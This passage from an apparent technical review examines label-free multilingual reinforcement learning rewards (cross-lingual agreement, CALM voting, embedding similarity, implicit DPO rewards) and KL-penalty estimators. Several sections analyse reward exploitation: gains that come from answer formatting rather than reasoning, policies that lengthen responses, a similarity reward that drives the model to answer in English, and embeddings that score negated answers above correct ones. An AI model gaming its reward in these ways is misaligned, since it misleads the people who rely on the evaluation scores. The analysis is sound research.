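For the 7-billion model, comparing answers across languages clearly beat comparing them within one. The choice between English and the pool mattered much less, and the 1.7-point difference could be due to chance. Elhady and colleagues suggest that English did slightly better because the model was at least 18 points more accurate in English than in any other language. They still prefer the pool in general, since other models and subjects may have no dominant language.

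The English scores hint at the danger in the worked example. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's English accuracy fell only under the pooled target, where answers in weaker languages can outvote the English ones. This evidence is weak because the 7-billion-parameter model showed no such loss.

The 66.0 in the table is harder to explain. On an English question, the same-language target is the English target, so both runs rewarded English rollouts by the same rule. Yet the two models ended up 14.8 points apart in English. Training the other languages toward their own wrong answers may have damaged English too, or results may vary a lot from run to run. Repeating each run a few times would help show which explanation is right.

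The models also improved in languages absent from training. After training on Bengali alone, the 7-billion model gained 23.8 points in Bengali and an average of 15.6 in the other languages. After training on Bengali and French, it gained 18.2 points in the remaining languages. The 1.5-billion model gained only 4.0 to 6.2 points in unseen languages.

Training on Bengali alone improved the unseen languages by about as much as the full method improved all the languages. With only one training language, the pooled target is identical to the same-language target, so this run could not reward agreement between languages. Something more general than cross-lingual agreement seems to have contributed to the improvement, and the format of the answers is an obvious candidate.

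The improvements were smaller on other benchmarks. The three Qwen models gained 2.1, 4.3 and 4.7 points on mGPQA, a multilingual set of multiple-choice science questions. On two multilingual mathematics benchmarks, they gained 1.9, 3.2 and 6.2 points (MMATH) and 0.6, 2.5 and 3.4 points (PolyMath). s1, a rival method that fine-tunes the model on English reasoning, came close on MGSM (75.6 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model) and did better on MMATH for the two smaller models. With the 14-billion-parameter model, answers averaged 366 tokens under s1 and 216 under the agreement method.

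### How much of the gain is better reasoning?

The size of the MGSM gains depends on the untrained models' scores, and the Chinese baseline is doubtful, as is the low Spanish one mentioned earlier. Elhady and colleagues report 49.2 percent in Chinese for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.6 percent for the same model on a Chinese version of GSM8K. The questions are not identical, but the two papers' scores differ by only 10.6 points in English (78.6 against 89.2), compared with 34.4 in Chinese.

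A comparison on MGSM itself supports the same conclusion. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) reports that the untrained 7-billion-parameter model averages 58.7 percent over MGSM's ten languages, using the benchmark's reasoning prompts in each language. In Elhady and colleagues' results, the ten languages other than English average 40.8 percent before training and 57.0 percent after. The untrained model in the first paper thus scores slightly higher than the trained model in the second. The first paper's model gave 99 percent of its responses in the language of the question, so switching to English doesn't explain its score.

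The baselines are also inconsistent with one another. Before training, the 1.5-billion model beat the 7-billion model in Spanish (48.8 to 40.2 percent) and in Russian (46.5 to 37.4). The 14-billion model scored only 44.0 percent in Russian, and its rise to 88.4 is one of the largest gains in the paper. A larger model of the same family probably isn't really worse at grade-school arithmetic in Russian, so the prompt or the way the answers were read is again the more likely cause.

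Prompting alone produces much of the improvement that training does. When Elhady and colleagues asked the untrained 7-billion-parameter model to reason in English, its average over Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese rose from 43.8 to 65.3 percent. Training raised the same average to 67.5 percent. On mGPQA, the English prompt improved the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 3.8 points, compared with 4.3 for training. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.0 and 4.7 points. However, the trained model reasons in the user's language, which was one of the aims. The prompt also did little for Bengali and lowered Thai from 54.8 to 44.0 percent, while training raised Thai to 73.2 percent.

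Answer format may also matter. Peter and colleagues describe a widely used MGSM parser that looks for a fixed answer phrase in the question's language and returns nothing if the phrase is missing, so a model that solves the problem but words its conclusion differently gets no credit. Reinforcement learning can raise the score by teaching the model to use the expected phrase, even if its arithmetic doesn't improve.

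Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect in English for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. He scored the same saved responses twice, once with answer extractors from public code and once with an extractor that also accepts answers stated in ordinary text. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 points with the public extractors to 4.0 with the other, so 82 percent of the original gain came from format. On GSM8K and the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, extractors that read only a boxed answer showed almost no gain from format, because the base models already put their answers in the box.

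Lyu found little gain from format on free-form arithmetic, the kind of problem in MGSM, but he tested only English. A model that follows the expected format in English may not do so in Russian or Thai. The mGPQA gains are closer to the kind he found to come mostly from format, since that benchmark is multiple-choice and lies outside the training subject.

An agreement reward could teach format efficiently. Suppose a parser misreads most of the French answers but reads the English ones correctly. Under the English target, a French rollout earns a high reward only if its answer is right and readable, whereas under the same-language target, a consistent misreading counts as agreement and earns a high reward. The English and pooled targets may therefore have produced better results because the training taught better arithmetic or because it taught more readable answers.

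The same doubt applies to other work on learning without labels. In an essay on seven popular papers about reinforcement learning for reasoning, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most reported baselines well below the models' official or independently measured scores. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when properly evaluated.

A good part of the MGSM gain probably comes from format and prompting, though none of these comparisons measures how much. Lyu's procedure would measure this by rescoring both models' saved responses with one extractor that handles each language's conventions. Without such a check, the 21.7-point gain for the 14-billion-parameter model is best read as an upper bound on the improvement in reasoning.

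The training seems to have done more than sharpening, which means concentrating probability on answers the model already preferred. A vote over 32 rollouts from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, each in the language of the question, averaged 50.8 percent. After training, a single answer averaged 59.3 percent. Sharpening within each language would normally raise single answers to about the level of the vote, so the extra 8.5 points must have another source. They could come from knowledge carried over from a stronger language or from better formatting.

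### CALM and voting across languages

Before this reward was introduced, *CALM* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) pooled a model's answers by taking a vote across languages, then trained the model to prefer the winning answer. It used multiple-choice knowledge questions, which a model may answer correctly in French or Chinese but not in English. In the paper's data, the vote was modestly more accurate than the answers in any single language.

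Google Translate, not the model, supplied any missing translations. The model answered each question three times each in English, Chinese and French, explaining its reasoning each time. The option with the most votes became the pseudo-label. Wang, Fan and colleagues then paired a response that gave the winning option with one that gave another, and translated the winning response into the language of the losing one.

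They trained on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons instead of rewards. For a question with a winning response w and a losing response l, DPO minimizes

−log σ( β [ log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l)) ] ),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the policy makes w more probable relative to l than the reference model did. The constant β, here 0.1, controls how strongly training holds the policy to the reference model. The vote takes place once, before training, so a wrong winner can't gain further votes as the policy changes. In the method of Elhady and colleagues the tally is taken afresh from new rollouts, and an early error can reinforce itself.

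The table shows accuracy on MedQA (medical exam questions) and X-CSQA (a test of common sense). In the gold-label runs, Wang, Fan and colleagues used DPO only on pairs whose winning answer was correct.

| Model and training | MedQA English | MedQA Chinese | X-CSQA English | X-CSQA Chinese | X-CSQA French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 60.1 | 56.2 | 73.1 | 52.1 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, CALM | 63.5 | 59.5 | 74.1 | 57.6 | 65.0 |
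| Llama-3-8B, gold labels | 62.5 | 59.3 | 74.0 | 54.3 | 64.1 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 49.8 | 36.4 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 51.6 |
| Mistral-7B, CALM | 52.9 | 38.5 | 68.1 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Mistral-7B, gold labels | 52.4 | 38.1 | 73.2 | 51.8 | 55.0 |

CALM matched or beat the gold-label runs everywhere except in English on X-CSQA with Mistral. Wang, Fan and colleagues conclude that even pairs whose winning response is wrong can help, perhaps because that response reflects a better understanding of the question. In their example, the question is what a farmer who can raise a good chicken is not yet ready to "move up" to, and the correct answer is a cow. The losing response was a hen. The winning response was a rooster, which is also wrong, but its reasoning correctly included that the answer should be something more demanding than a chicken.

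A simpler explanation is that the gold labels were used only to remove pairs. This left those runs with less training data, and it dropped questions where the vote was wrong instead of correcting their answers. The comparison shows that filtering the votes gained little, but it does not show that voting is as good as training on the correct answer to every question.

Wang, Fan and colleagues also report that CALM helps languages outside its training set, and that the benefit grows with the number of languages in the vote. Japanese accuracy was 42.5 percent after training on English alone and 44.0 percent after training on English, French and Chinese. Both figures are below the 49.2 percent they report for the untrained model, so the evidence for such transfer is weak.

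Multiple-choice scores also depend on how the scoring program finds the chosen letter. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that took the last option mentioned in a response as the answer. This penalized models that answered first and then explained why the other options were wrong, and on one test it produced a false gain of 29.8 points for a fine-tuned model.

### When the vote goes wrong

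Liu, Qi and colleagues reran CALM on five newer models as a comparison for their own method, DCO, which draws its agreement signal from a frozen copy of the model. They used MMMLU, a general-knowledge test that human translators put into 14 languages, and trained on 12 languages at once. CALM made all five models more consistent across languages. English accuracy didn't improve for any of them, and it fell by about two points for three of them. Accuracy in the other languages rose by 4.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B, was flat for Gemma-3-12B, and fell for the other three models, with the largest drop, 5.0 points, in Llama-3.1-8B.

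Liu, Qi and colleagues blame languages in which a model is close to guessing, and argue that votes from those languages corrupt the pseudo-labels. They name Swahili and Yoruba, where most of the models did no better than chance. But they had left both languages out of this experiment for that reason, so it doesn't test their explanation. Among the remaining languages, Llama-3.1-8B did worst in Hindi, scoring 35.0 percent on questions with four options.

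A language in which the model is consistently wrong does more harm to the vote than one in which it guesses at random. Suppose each answer counts as one vote, and in six languages the model handles well, it picks the correct option A four times and B twice. If it guesses evenly among four options in three weaker languages, B wins outright about 2 percent of the time and ties about 9 percent of the time. If it instead picks B in all three, perhaps because they share a mistranslation or because the model defaults to one letter, B wins five to four every time.

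The difference in scoring may also explain why the original gains did not reappear. Wang, Fan and colleagues had the model write an explanation and an answer, while Liu, Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. Comparing probabilities needs no parser, so a model can't score higher just by stating its answer more clearly. If part of CALM's original improvement came from clearer answers, that part would have disappeared in the rerun.

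## Comparing answers that are free text

A program can easily check whether two answers are the same number or letter, but not whether two pieces of written advice agree. Two good replies about treating a burn, one in English and one in Swahili, may share few phrases, and a single "not" can reverse the advice. For free text, researchers have replaced exact matching with scores based on shared reasoning steps, similarity of meaning, or the model's own probabilities.

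### Counting shared steps in the reasoning

Solutions to mathematics problems can be compared on their reasoning as well as their final answers. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained models called M-Thinker with a "cross-lingual thinking alignment" reward, which compares the model's reasoning in a language such as Thai with its reasoning about the English version of the question. An outside model, DeepSeek-V3, lists the key results in the English reasoning, such as equations, intermediate values and the final answer, and looks for an equivalent of each in the Thai reasoning. The score is the fraction it finds, so six out of eight key results would give 0.75.

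The full reward also uses gold labels. A response with a format error, or one that strays from the question's language, earns −1. Any other response earns

R = accuracy × (1 + alignment),

where accuracy is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The Thai solution therefore earns 1.75 if its answer is right and nothing if it is wrong, however closely it follows the English. The English reasoning also comes from a response with a correct answer. These checks keep the model from earning a reward for agreeing with its own mistake, but they require an answer key as well as a much larger model to act as judge.

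Zhang, Liang and colleagues found a small benefit from the alignment score. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five languages and tested it on ten, counting a correct answer only if it was in the question's language. On the MMATH benchmark, the model scored 36.9 percent with the alignment score and 34.4 percent without it. Accuracy in Arabic, which was not a training language, fell from 19.8 to 6.4 percent, mainly because the model answered fewer Arabic questions in Arabic. Luck also played some part in the comparison, because they tested checkpoints every five steps late in training and kept the best.

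The score depends heavily on the judge. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in place of DeepSeek-V3, accuracy was 32.9 percent, lower than with no alignment score. Even a perfect judge would give a low score to a correct solution that uses a different method. Suppose eight Thai rollouts all reach the right answer. Seven have an alignment score of 0.9, and the eighth solves the problem another way and scores 0.1. Its reward is 1.1 and the others' is 1.9, so GRPO gives it an advantage of about −2.6 and makes a correct solution less probable.

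### Similarity to a stronger model's English answer

In *Aligning Multilingual Reasoning with Verifiable Semantics from a High-Resource Expert Model*, Faisal, Song and colleagues (2025) train a model without an answer key. Their method, PB-RLSVR, compares each response with an English reference that a stronger outside model, Qwen3-235B, wrote for the same question. They removed malformed references but don't describe checking whether the rest were correct, and they acknowledge that the quality of the outside model limits the method.

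The comparison relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and places texts with related meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. PB-RLSVR computes this similarity twice for the reasoning, once directly across languages and once after a translation model has put the response into English. It scores the final answer separately with COMET, the translation metric from the earlier discussion of mistranslated questions, treating the model's answer as a translation of the English one. The reward is the sum of the three scores, or zero if the format is wrong.

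Faisal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions in eight languages. Its average accuracy over four multilingual benchmarks rose from 51.2 to 59.6 percent, compared with 53.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning on translated English responses. The benchmarks use numerical or multiple-choice answers, so the gain can't come from a judge's bias toward the model's style, although some of it may come from answers that are easier for the scoring program to parse. Because the benchmarks don't score free text, the results don't show whether the reward improves explanations or advice.

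They also tried simpler versions of the reward:

| Score for the answer | Score for the reasoning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | COMET | 53.1 |
| Embedding | Embedding | 57.4 |
| COMET | Embedding | 57.7 |
| COMET | Embedding after translation | 58.0 |
| COMET | Both embedding scores | 59.6 |

Faisal and colleagues chose COMET to score the final answer precisely, but using it instead of an embedding score for the answer added only 0.3 points. Changing the score for the reasoning made a much larger difference. In the full reward, the reasoning can contribute up to 2 and the answer only about 1, so a response that closely resembles the reference can get a high reward even if its conclusion is wrong.

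COMET is also a doubtful choice for checking short factual answers. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used COMET to choose among many sampled translations between English and German, then studied the errors in its choices. They found that COMET was not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names, and that extra training on synthetic examples did not fully fix this. Faisal and colleagues cite a later version, which may do better. If it doesn't, an answer of 1921 could receive nearly the same reward as the correct answer, 1912.

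### Probability under an English instruction

*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that needs no reference answer. It starts from a Llama-3-8B model already trained on English preferences with DPO, the training method that CALM also uses. Any response can then be scored by how much more probable it is under this model than under the version from before DPO.

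To score a Spanish response y, they pair it with the English version of the instruction, x_en, plus a request to answer in Spanish. The reward is

R = β log [ π(y | x_en) / π_ref(y | x_en) ] − α|y|,

where π is the model after DPO, π_ref is the model before it, |y| is the length of the response, and β and α are constants. If DPO made one response three times as probable and left another of equal length unchanged, the first scores higher by β log 3, or 1.10β. The model writes ten responses to each question, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a pair for another round of DPO.

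The reward uses no gold labels and comes directly from the trained model. But that model learned from the preference data in UltraFeedback, a collection of AI judgments about English responses, so outside models influence the reward indirectly.

Yang, Wu and colleagues measured the effect by having GPT-4 compare the model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After two rounds of training, the model's average win rate across five languages, adjusted for length, rose from 12.3 to 18.2 percent. In a separate experiment with languages in which the model was weaker, the unadjusted win rate rose from 14.2 to 29.6 percent in Thai but only from 3.4 to 6.3 percent in Swahili.

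The score is a fairly weak guide to quality. GPT-4o agreed with its ranking in 66 percent of the sampled pairs, even though each pair contained the best and worst of ten responses, which should be the easiest to rank. Agreement was 59 percent when the instruction was in the response's own language, and 52 percent, close to chance, when the model first translated the response into English. Yang, Wu and colleagues suspect that translation distorts the responses.

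The score also favors long responses. In one round of training, the average length rose from 1,695 to 2,474 without the length penalty and to 2,024 with it. The adjusted win rate was higher with the penalty, at 16.5 percent instead of 14.3. The win rate also depended on which reference model the policy was compared with. In the second round, it was 18.2 percent with the original model from before DPO as the reference and 16.7 percent with the first round's model. Yang, Wu and colleagues argue that a reference that changes with the policy makes it easier for the policy to exploit features such as length.

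The log-ratio is a sum over every token in the response, so a single fact can have little effect on it. Suppose a 400-token response contains one wrong word that lowers the log-ratio by 1. If the response's tone and layout raise the log-ratio by an average of 0.01 per token, they add 4, which outweighs the error.

*CPC-GRPO* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses a similar idea within one language. The model responds to several paraphrases of a prompt, then scores each response by how probable its tokens are under the other paraphrases. A response that is probable under all of them gets a higher reward than one that suits only one wording. The score leaves out the paraphrase that produced the response because a model usually gives high probability to its own output there.

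The signal in CPC-GRPO comes entirely from the model being trained. Kim and Kang report strong gains over the original Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B on RobustAlpacaEval. They also report that its average results on other reasoning tests match or beat those of other answer-free methods. Replacing the paraphrases with translations would give a two-language version, but Kim and Kang didn't test one.

A generic reply could score highly under this kind of reward because "It depends on your situation" is plausible under almost any wording of a question. A misconception could score equally highly if it is probable under the model regardless of the wording. Dividing by a reference model's probability, as Yang, Wu and colleagues do, partly corrects for generic replies, since they are probable under both models, but it does not correct for misconceptions that the English preference training has strengthened.

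### Similarity inside the model

In *LaCoMSA*, Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen (2026) compare responses using the model's internal vectors. A language model processes text in a series of layers. In the middle layers, the vectors for responses to the same question tend to be close together whatever the language, while in the last layers they separate by language. To score a Spanish response, Tran and colleagues take its vector from the middle of the network and compute its average cosine similarity to the vectors of ten English responses the model wrote to the same question.

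This score comes only from the trained model. Tran and colleagues use the scores to form preference pairs and train with DPO. Their main experiment starts from the same Llama-3-8B model that Yang, Wu and colleagues used, which had already learned English preferences.

When the similarity score was used alone, the model learned to answer in English. After two rounds, less than 1 percent of its responses to Spanish questions were in Spanish, down from 75 percent, and its average win rate in the GPT-4 comparison fell from 12.3 to 6.4 percent. An English response resembles other English responses, so it could score higher than a good Spanish one.

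LaCoMSA therefore multiplies the similarity, r, by a weight that depends on language:

R = r · σ(0.5(φ − r)).

Here φ measures how much closer the response's last-layer vector is to typical Spanish text than to typical English text, and σ is the same function as in DPO. Suppose an English response has r = 0.95 and φ = −0.3, while a Spanish one has r = 0.80 and φ = 0.3. The English response would rank higher on similarity alone. With the weight, the rewards are 0.33 for the English response and 0.35 for the Spanish one. The correction is small here, but DPO uses only the order of the two rewards.

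With the weight, the average win rate rose from 12.3 to 19.1 percent after two rounds, slightly above the 18.2 percent that Yang, Wu and colleagues reported for their method. The share of responses in the right language rose from 81 to 91 percent.

Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, could have hidden the failure of the simpler version, which has no language weight. After one round of training, the average mark GPT-4o gave the model for Russian rose from 6.0 to 8.2 out of 10, even though only 30 percent of the responses to Russian questions were in Russian.

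In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Tibetan text a reward of up to 1.5 for its similarity to reference texts. Anticipating mixed-language responses, they added 1.0 for responses entirely in the target script. They call this a hard constraint, but a mixed-language response with perfect similarity still earns 1.5, more than the 1.0 for a purely Tibetan response that earns no similarity reward.

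Even among responses in the right language, LaCoMSA favors typical ones. For an English question, it compares each English response with the model's other English responses, so the one closest to the rest scores highest, much as in a majority vote. If most of the responses contain the same factual error, one that repeats it may score higher than one that avoids it.

### When opposite answers look alike

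Similarity scores mostly measure whether two texts cover the same topic in a similar way, and contradictory answers often do. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives an example that can stand in for a reference answer and two responses. The reference is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity." One response paraphrases it as "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity," and the other adds "not" to it. Human annotators rated the paraphrase 0.96 out of 1 for similarity to the reference. The embedding model gte-base gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the contradiction 0.94.

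If these scores were the rewards for a group of two rollouts, the mean would be 0.88 and the standard deviation 0.06. GRPO would give the paraphrase an advantage of −1 and the contradiction +1, so training would make the false answer more probable. PB-RLSVR subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages would be −0.06 and +0.06, and the update would be smaller but in the same direction.

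Eight of the nine embedding models in Cao's example ranked the contradiction above the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. The models did better in a larger test, which used sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They placed a sentence closer to its own negation than to its partner about 23 percent of the time when the pair was rated nearly equivalent, and 52 percent of the time when it was rated only roughly similar.

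A single changed word may affect the similarity score even less in a long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields (2026)* compares two long sentences about research grants that differ by two words. Their similarity was 0.96 under the SONAR embedding model, and negating one of the sentences raised it to 0.98. PB-RLSVR applies its embedding scores to whole chains of reasoning, where one reversed step could easily go undetected.

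Yes-or-no questions are probably the most vulnerable. A model asked whether honey is safe for a six-month-old baby will often reuse the question's words, so the right answer and the dangerous one may differ only by "not". A correct answer that explains the risk of botulism could score lower than the dangerous one because it uses different words. These tests of negation used English text and separate embedding models, so they don't show how often the error occurs between English and Swahili, or in the internal vectors that LaCoMSA compares.

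The large gains in win rate, as judged by GPT-4, did not come with similar gains in factual accuracy, which is another reason for caution. After two rounds, the method of Yang, Wu and colleagues raised the win rate by about half, but accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, rose only from 53.5 to 53.6 percent. With LaCoMSA it reached 55.1 percent, while accuracy on the science questions of ARC fell from 46.5 to 45.6. Both teams ran these tests to check that training did no harm, and it mostly didn't.

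Cao improved the detection of negation by giving more weight to the parts of the embedding that best separate paraphrases from contradictions. A more direct approach uses natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. *MENLI (2022)* tested translation metrics built this way and found them much better than standard ones at catching wrong names, wrong numbers and negations. However, they were mostly no better than chance at catching fluency errors, so a reward based on them would need a separate fluency check.

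## The token-level KL penalty

The agreement reward determines which responses training makes more likely, and the KL penalty, computed one token at a time, limits how far training shifts the model toward them.

### One log-ratio per token

For a question x, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy π from the reference model π_ref is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ],

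where E averages over the responses y that the policy writes. As Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, point out, nobody can compute this average exactly, because there are far too many possible responses. Training programs estimate it from the rollouts they already have.

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token. Suppose a Swahili solution to the robe problem ends with the three tokens "Jibu ni 3" ("The answer is 3"). The program looks up each token's probability under both models, given the question and everything written so far.

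| Token | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jibu | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.22 |
| ni | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.69 |

The log-ratios add up to 0.86, so the policy is about 2.4 times as likely as the reference model to write these three tokens. The penalty is this sum multiplied by a coefficient, β, which gives about 0.009 when β = 0.01.

The log-ratio for "ni" is negative because the policy gives that token less probability than the reference model does. The policy therefore gives more to the alternatives, 0.10 in total instead of 0.05. If we treat the alternatives as a single token, their log-ratio is +0.693, and the average over both cases under the policy is 0.9 × (−0.054) + 0.1 × 0.693, or about 0.021.

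This average is never negative. Let z be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. The logarithm of z is at most z − 1, and z averages 1 over the policy's choices because the reference model's probabilities add up to 1. The average of −log z is therefore at least zero, and it equals zero only when the two models give every token the same probability.

### Three estimators

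The plain log-ratio, −log z, is called k1. It is correct on average but noisy, since it can be negative for one token and large for the next. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) recommended half the squared log-ratio, now known as k2, as a steadier estimate and showed how to remove its bias. The usual unbiased version, k3, is z − 1 − log z. It is never negative because it is the difference between the two sides of the inequality above.

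For the second token in the example, the three estimators give these values:

| Estimator | Policy writes "ni" | Policy writes something else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 = −log z | −0.054 | 0.693 | 0.021 |
| k2 = ½(log z)² | 0.001 | 0.240 | 0.025 |
| k3 = z − 1 − log z | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.021 |

The true divergence is 0.021, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is slightly too high. The k3 estimate is also more precise than k1, with about a quarter of the standard deviation. In training, the value of the estimate matters less than how it changes the policy's probabilities, which depends on where the program puts the estimate.

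### In the reward or in the loss

A program can subtract the penalty from the reward. It then treats the penalty as a fixed number, and the policy-gradient update makes heavily penalized responses less probable. It can instead add the estimator to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and differentiate it directly. Shah and colleagues note that GRPO made the second approach popular.

Shah and colleagues worked out the gradients for k1 and k3 in both places, then tested them by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with gold labels. Only k1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient, and training with it was stable.

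When k1 is added to the loss, it doesn't pull the policy toward the reference model on average. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so the gradient of the log-ratio is just the gradient of log π, which averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy. The term therefore only adds noise to the gradient. Shah and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and saw instability in Qwen at 0.1 and 1 and in Llama at 0.05, 0.3 and 1.

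Putting k3 in the reward led to collapse, and a small calculation suggests why. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 10 percent and the policy now gives it only 5 percent. The k1 value is −0.69, so subtracting it from the reward gives the token a small bonus, which helps its probability recover. The k3 value is +0.31, compared with about 0.001 for the other tokens, so subtracting it pushes the token's probability even further below the reference model's.

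GRPO's usual choice, k3 in the loss, also has a biased gradient, but it trained stably. Its gradient multiplies the gradient of log π by 1 − z, whereas an unbiased one would multiply it by −log z. If the policy raises a token's probability from the reference model's 0.1 percent to 99.9 percent, 1 − z is about 1 and −log z is about 6.9. The gradient of GRPO's penalty is therefore much weaker when the policy gives high probability to a token that the reference model gives low probability.

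In the variant of REINFORCE++ for reasoning tasks, Hu and colleagues add k2, half the squared log-ratio, to the loss. Its gradient is the log-ratio times the gradient of log π, which gives an unbiased gradient for the KL penalty at each token, even though k2 is a slightly biased estimate of the divergence itself.

Shafayat and colleagues used k3 in the reward, and training with that arrangement collapsed in tests by Shah and colleagues. This probably doesn't explain why Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote training collapsed on the hardest problems, because their gold-label runs used the same setup and kept improving, and their coefficient was only 0.001.

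### The formula in PASMR

PASMR uses k1 in the reward, with the model from the end of the supervised stage as the reference model. Zhao and colleagues give the reward for token i of a response with L tokens as

R_i = m − 0.01 · log( π(a_i) / π_ref(a_i) ) for i < L, and R_L = m,

where a_i is the token, both probabilities depend on the preceding tokens, and m is the match score of 1, 0.1 or 0. The penalty covers the English question as well as the Swahili solution, because the policy writes both.

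Taken literally, this formula awards the match score at every token. The penalty could cancel a score of 1 at a token only if the log-ratio there were 100, which would make the token about 10⁴³ times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, far more than any realistic change.

The formula would also favor long responses. Zhao and colleagues credit each token with the rewards of the tokens after it, discounted by 1 percent per step. Before penalties, the first token of a matching response would receive a total reward of about 86 if the response had 200 tokens and about 94 if it had 300. The last token would receive nothing, and no token would be penalized for its own log-ratio.

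These oddities suggest loose notation rather than a deliberate design. REINFORCE++, the algorithm that PASMR uses, counts the score once per response. In the basic version that Hu and colleagues describe, the advantage of token t before normalization is

A_t = r − β · (sum of the log-ratios from token t to the end),

where r is the score for the whole response. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.models.utils*, from another training library, follows the same pattern: it adds the score at the last token and subtracts a penalty at every token. The notes that Zhao and colleagues published with their code point to line 873 of one file for the main change but don't describe the reward, so they don't settle which version produced the results.

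A response of 300 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.05 has a total penalty of 0.15. If the score counts once, that penalty is a sixth of the 0.9 that separates a match from a mismatch. If the score counts at every token, a match is worth 270 more than a mismatch before discounting, and the penalty is negligible. Even if the score counts only once, a matching response's summed log-ratio would have to be 90 higher than a mismatching one's for the penalty to cancel its advantage.

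### Where the reward and the penalty balance

Suppose the reward for each response to a question is fixed and counts once. Training then tries to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Rearranging the terms gives

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*),

where

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and Z is the constant that makes these probabilities add up to 1. The term β log Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the last divergence can't be negative. The best possible policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, apply this formula to the majority-vote reward in a single language.

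In the robe problem, suppose the reference model usually fails to account for the word "half", so it gives the wrong answer, 4, 60 percent of the time and the right answer, 3, 40 percent of the time. The pseudo-label is 4, so responses ending in 4 earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The optimum depends on β as follows.

| β | Factor that multiplies the odds of the wrong answer | Probability of the wrong answer at the optimum |
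|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 65% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.997% |
| 0.01 | e¹⁰⁰, about 10⁴³ | practically 100% |

The same table would apply if the reference model had given the right answer a probability of 60 percent and the reward had favored it, because neither the reference model's probabilities nor the reward in the formula depends on which answer is true.

The KL penalty is small when the policy becomes certain of an answer that was already common. Moving all the probability to an answer that had 60 percent gives a divergence of log(1/0.6), or 0.51, if the responses ending in that answer keep their relative frequencies. With β = 0.01, the penalty would be 0.005, and the average reward would rise by 0.4.

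These figures also assume that the reference model stays frozen. If the program replaced it with the current policy after each round, the factors would compound. With β = 0.5 and training to the optimum each time, the wrong answer's probability would rise from 60 percent to 92 percent, then to 98.8 and 99.8 percent. With a frozen reference model, it would stop at 92 percent. He et al. analyze the majority-vote reward with the current policy as the starting point at every step.

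### Why training stops short of the optimum

He and colleagues point out that a real run makes one gradient update per step, which moves the policy only part of the way. The one-parameter policy from the first section shows how slow the rest of the journey becomes. Let p be the probability of the rewarded answer and Δ the amount by which training has raised its log-odds. The slope that the update follows is

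p(1 − p)(1 − βΔ).

At the start, p is 0.6 and Δ is zero, so the slope is 0.24 and the penalty has no effect. Once Δ reaches 5, the wrong answer has a probability of 99.6 percent. With β = 0.01, the penalty then cancels only 5 percent of the reward's effect on the slope, but the factor p(1 − p) has shrunk from 0.24 to 0.0045. From then on, the log-odds grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and reaching the optimum would take roughly e¹⁰⁰ steps. With β = 0.5, by contrast, the slope reaches zero at Δ = 2, which gives the wrong answer the 92 percent probability shown in the table.

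Sampling slows training further. At 99.6 percent, about 87 percent of groups of 32 rollouts are unanimous, and the rewards in a unanimous group provide no learning signal for GRPO. A penalty in the loss still pulls the policy slightly back toward the reference model on those groups.

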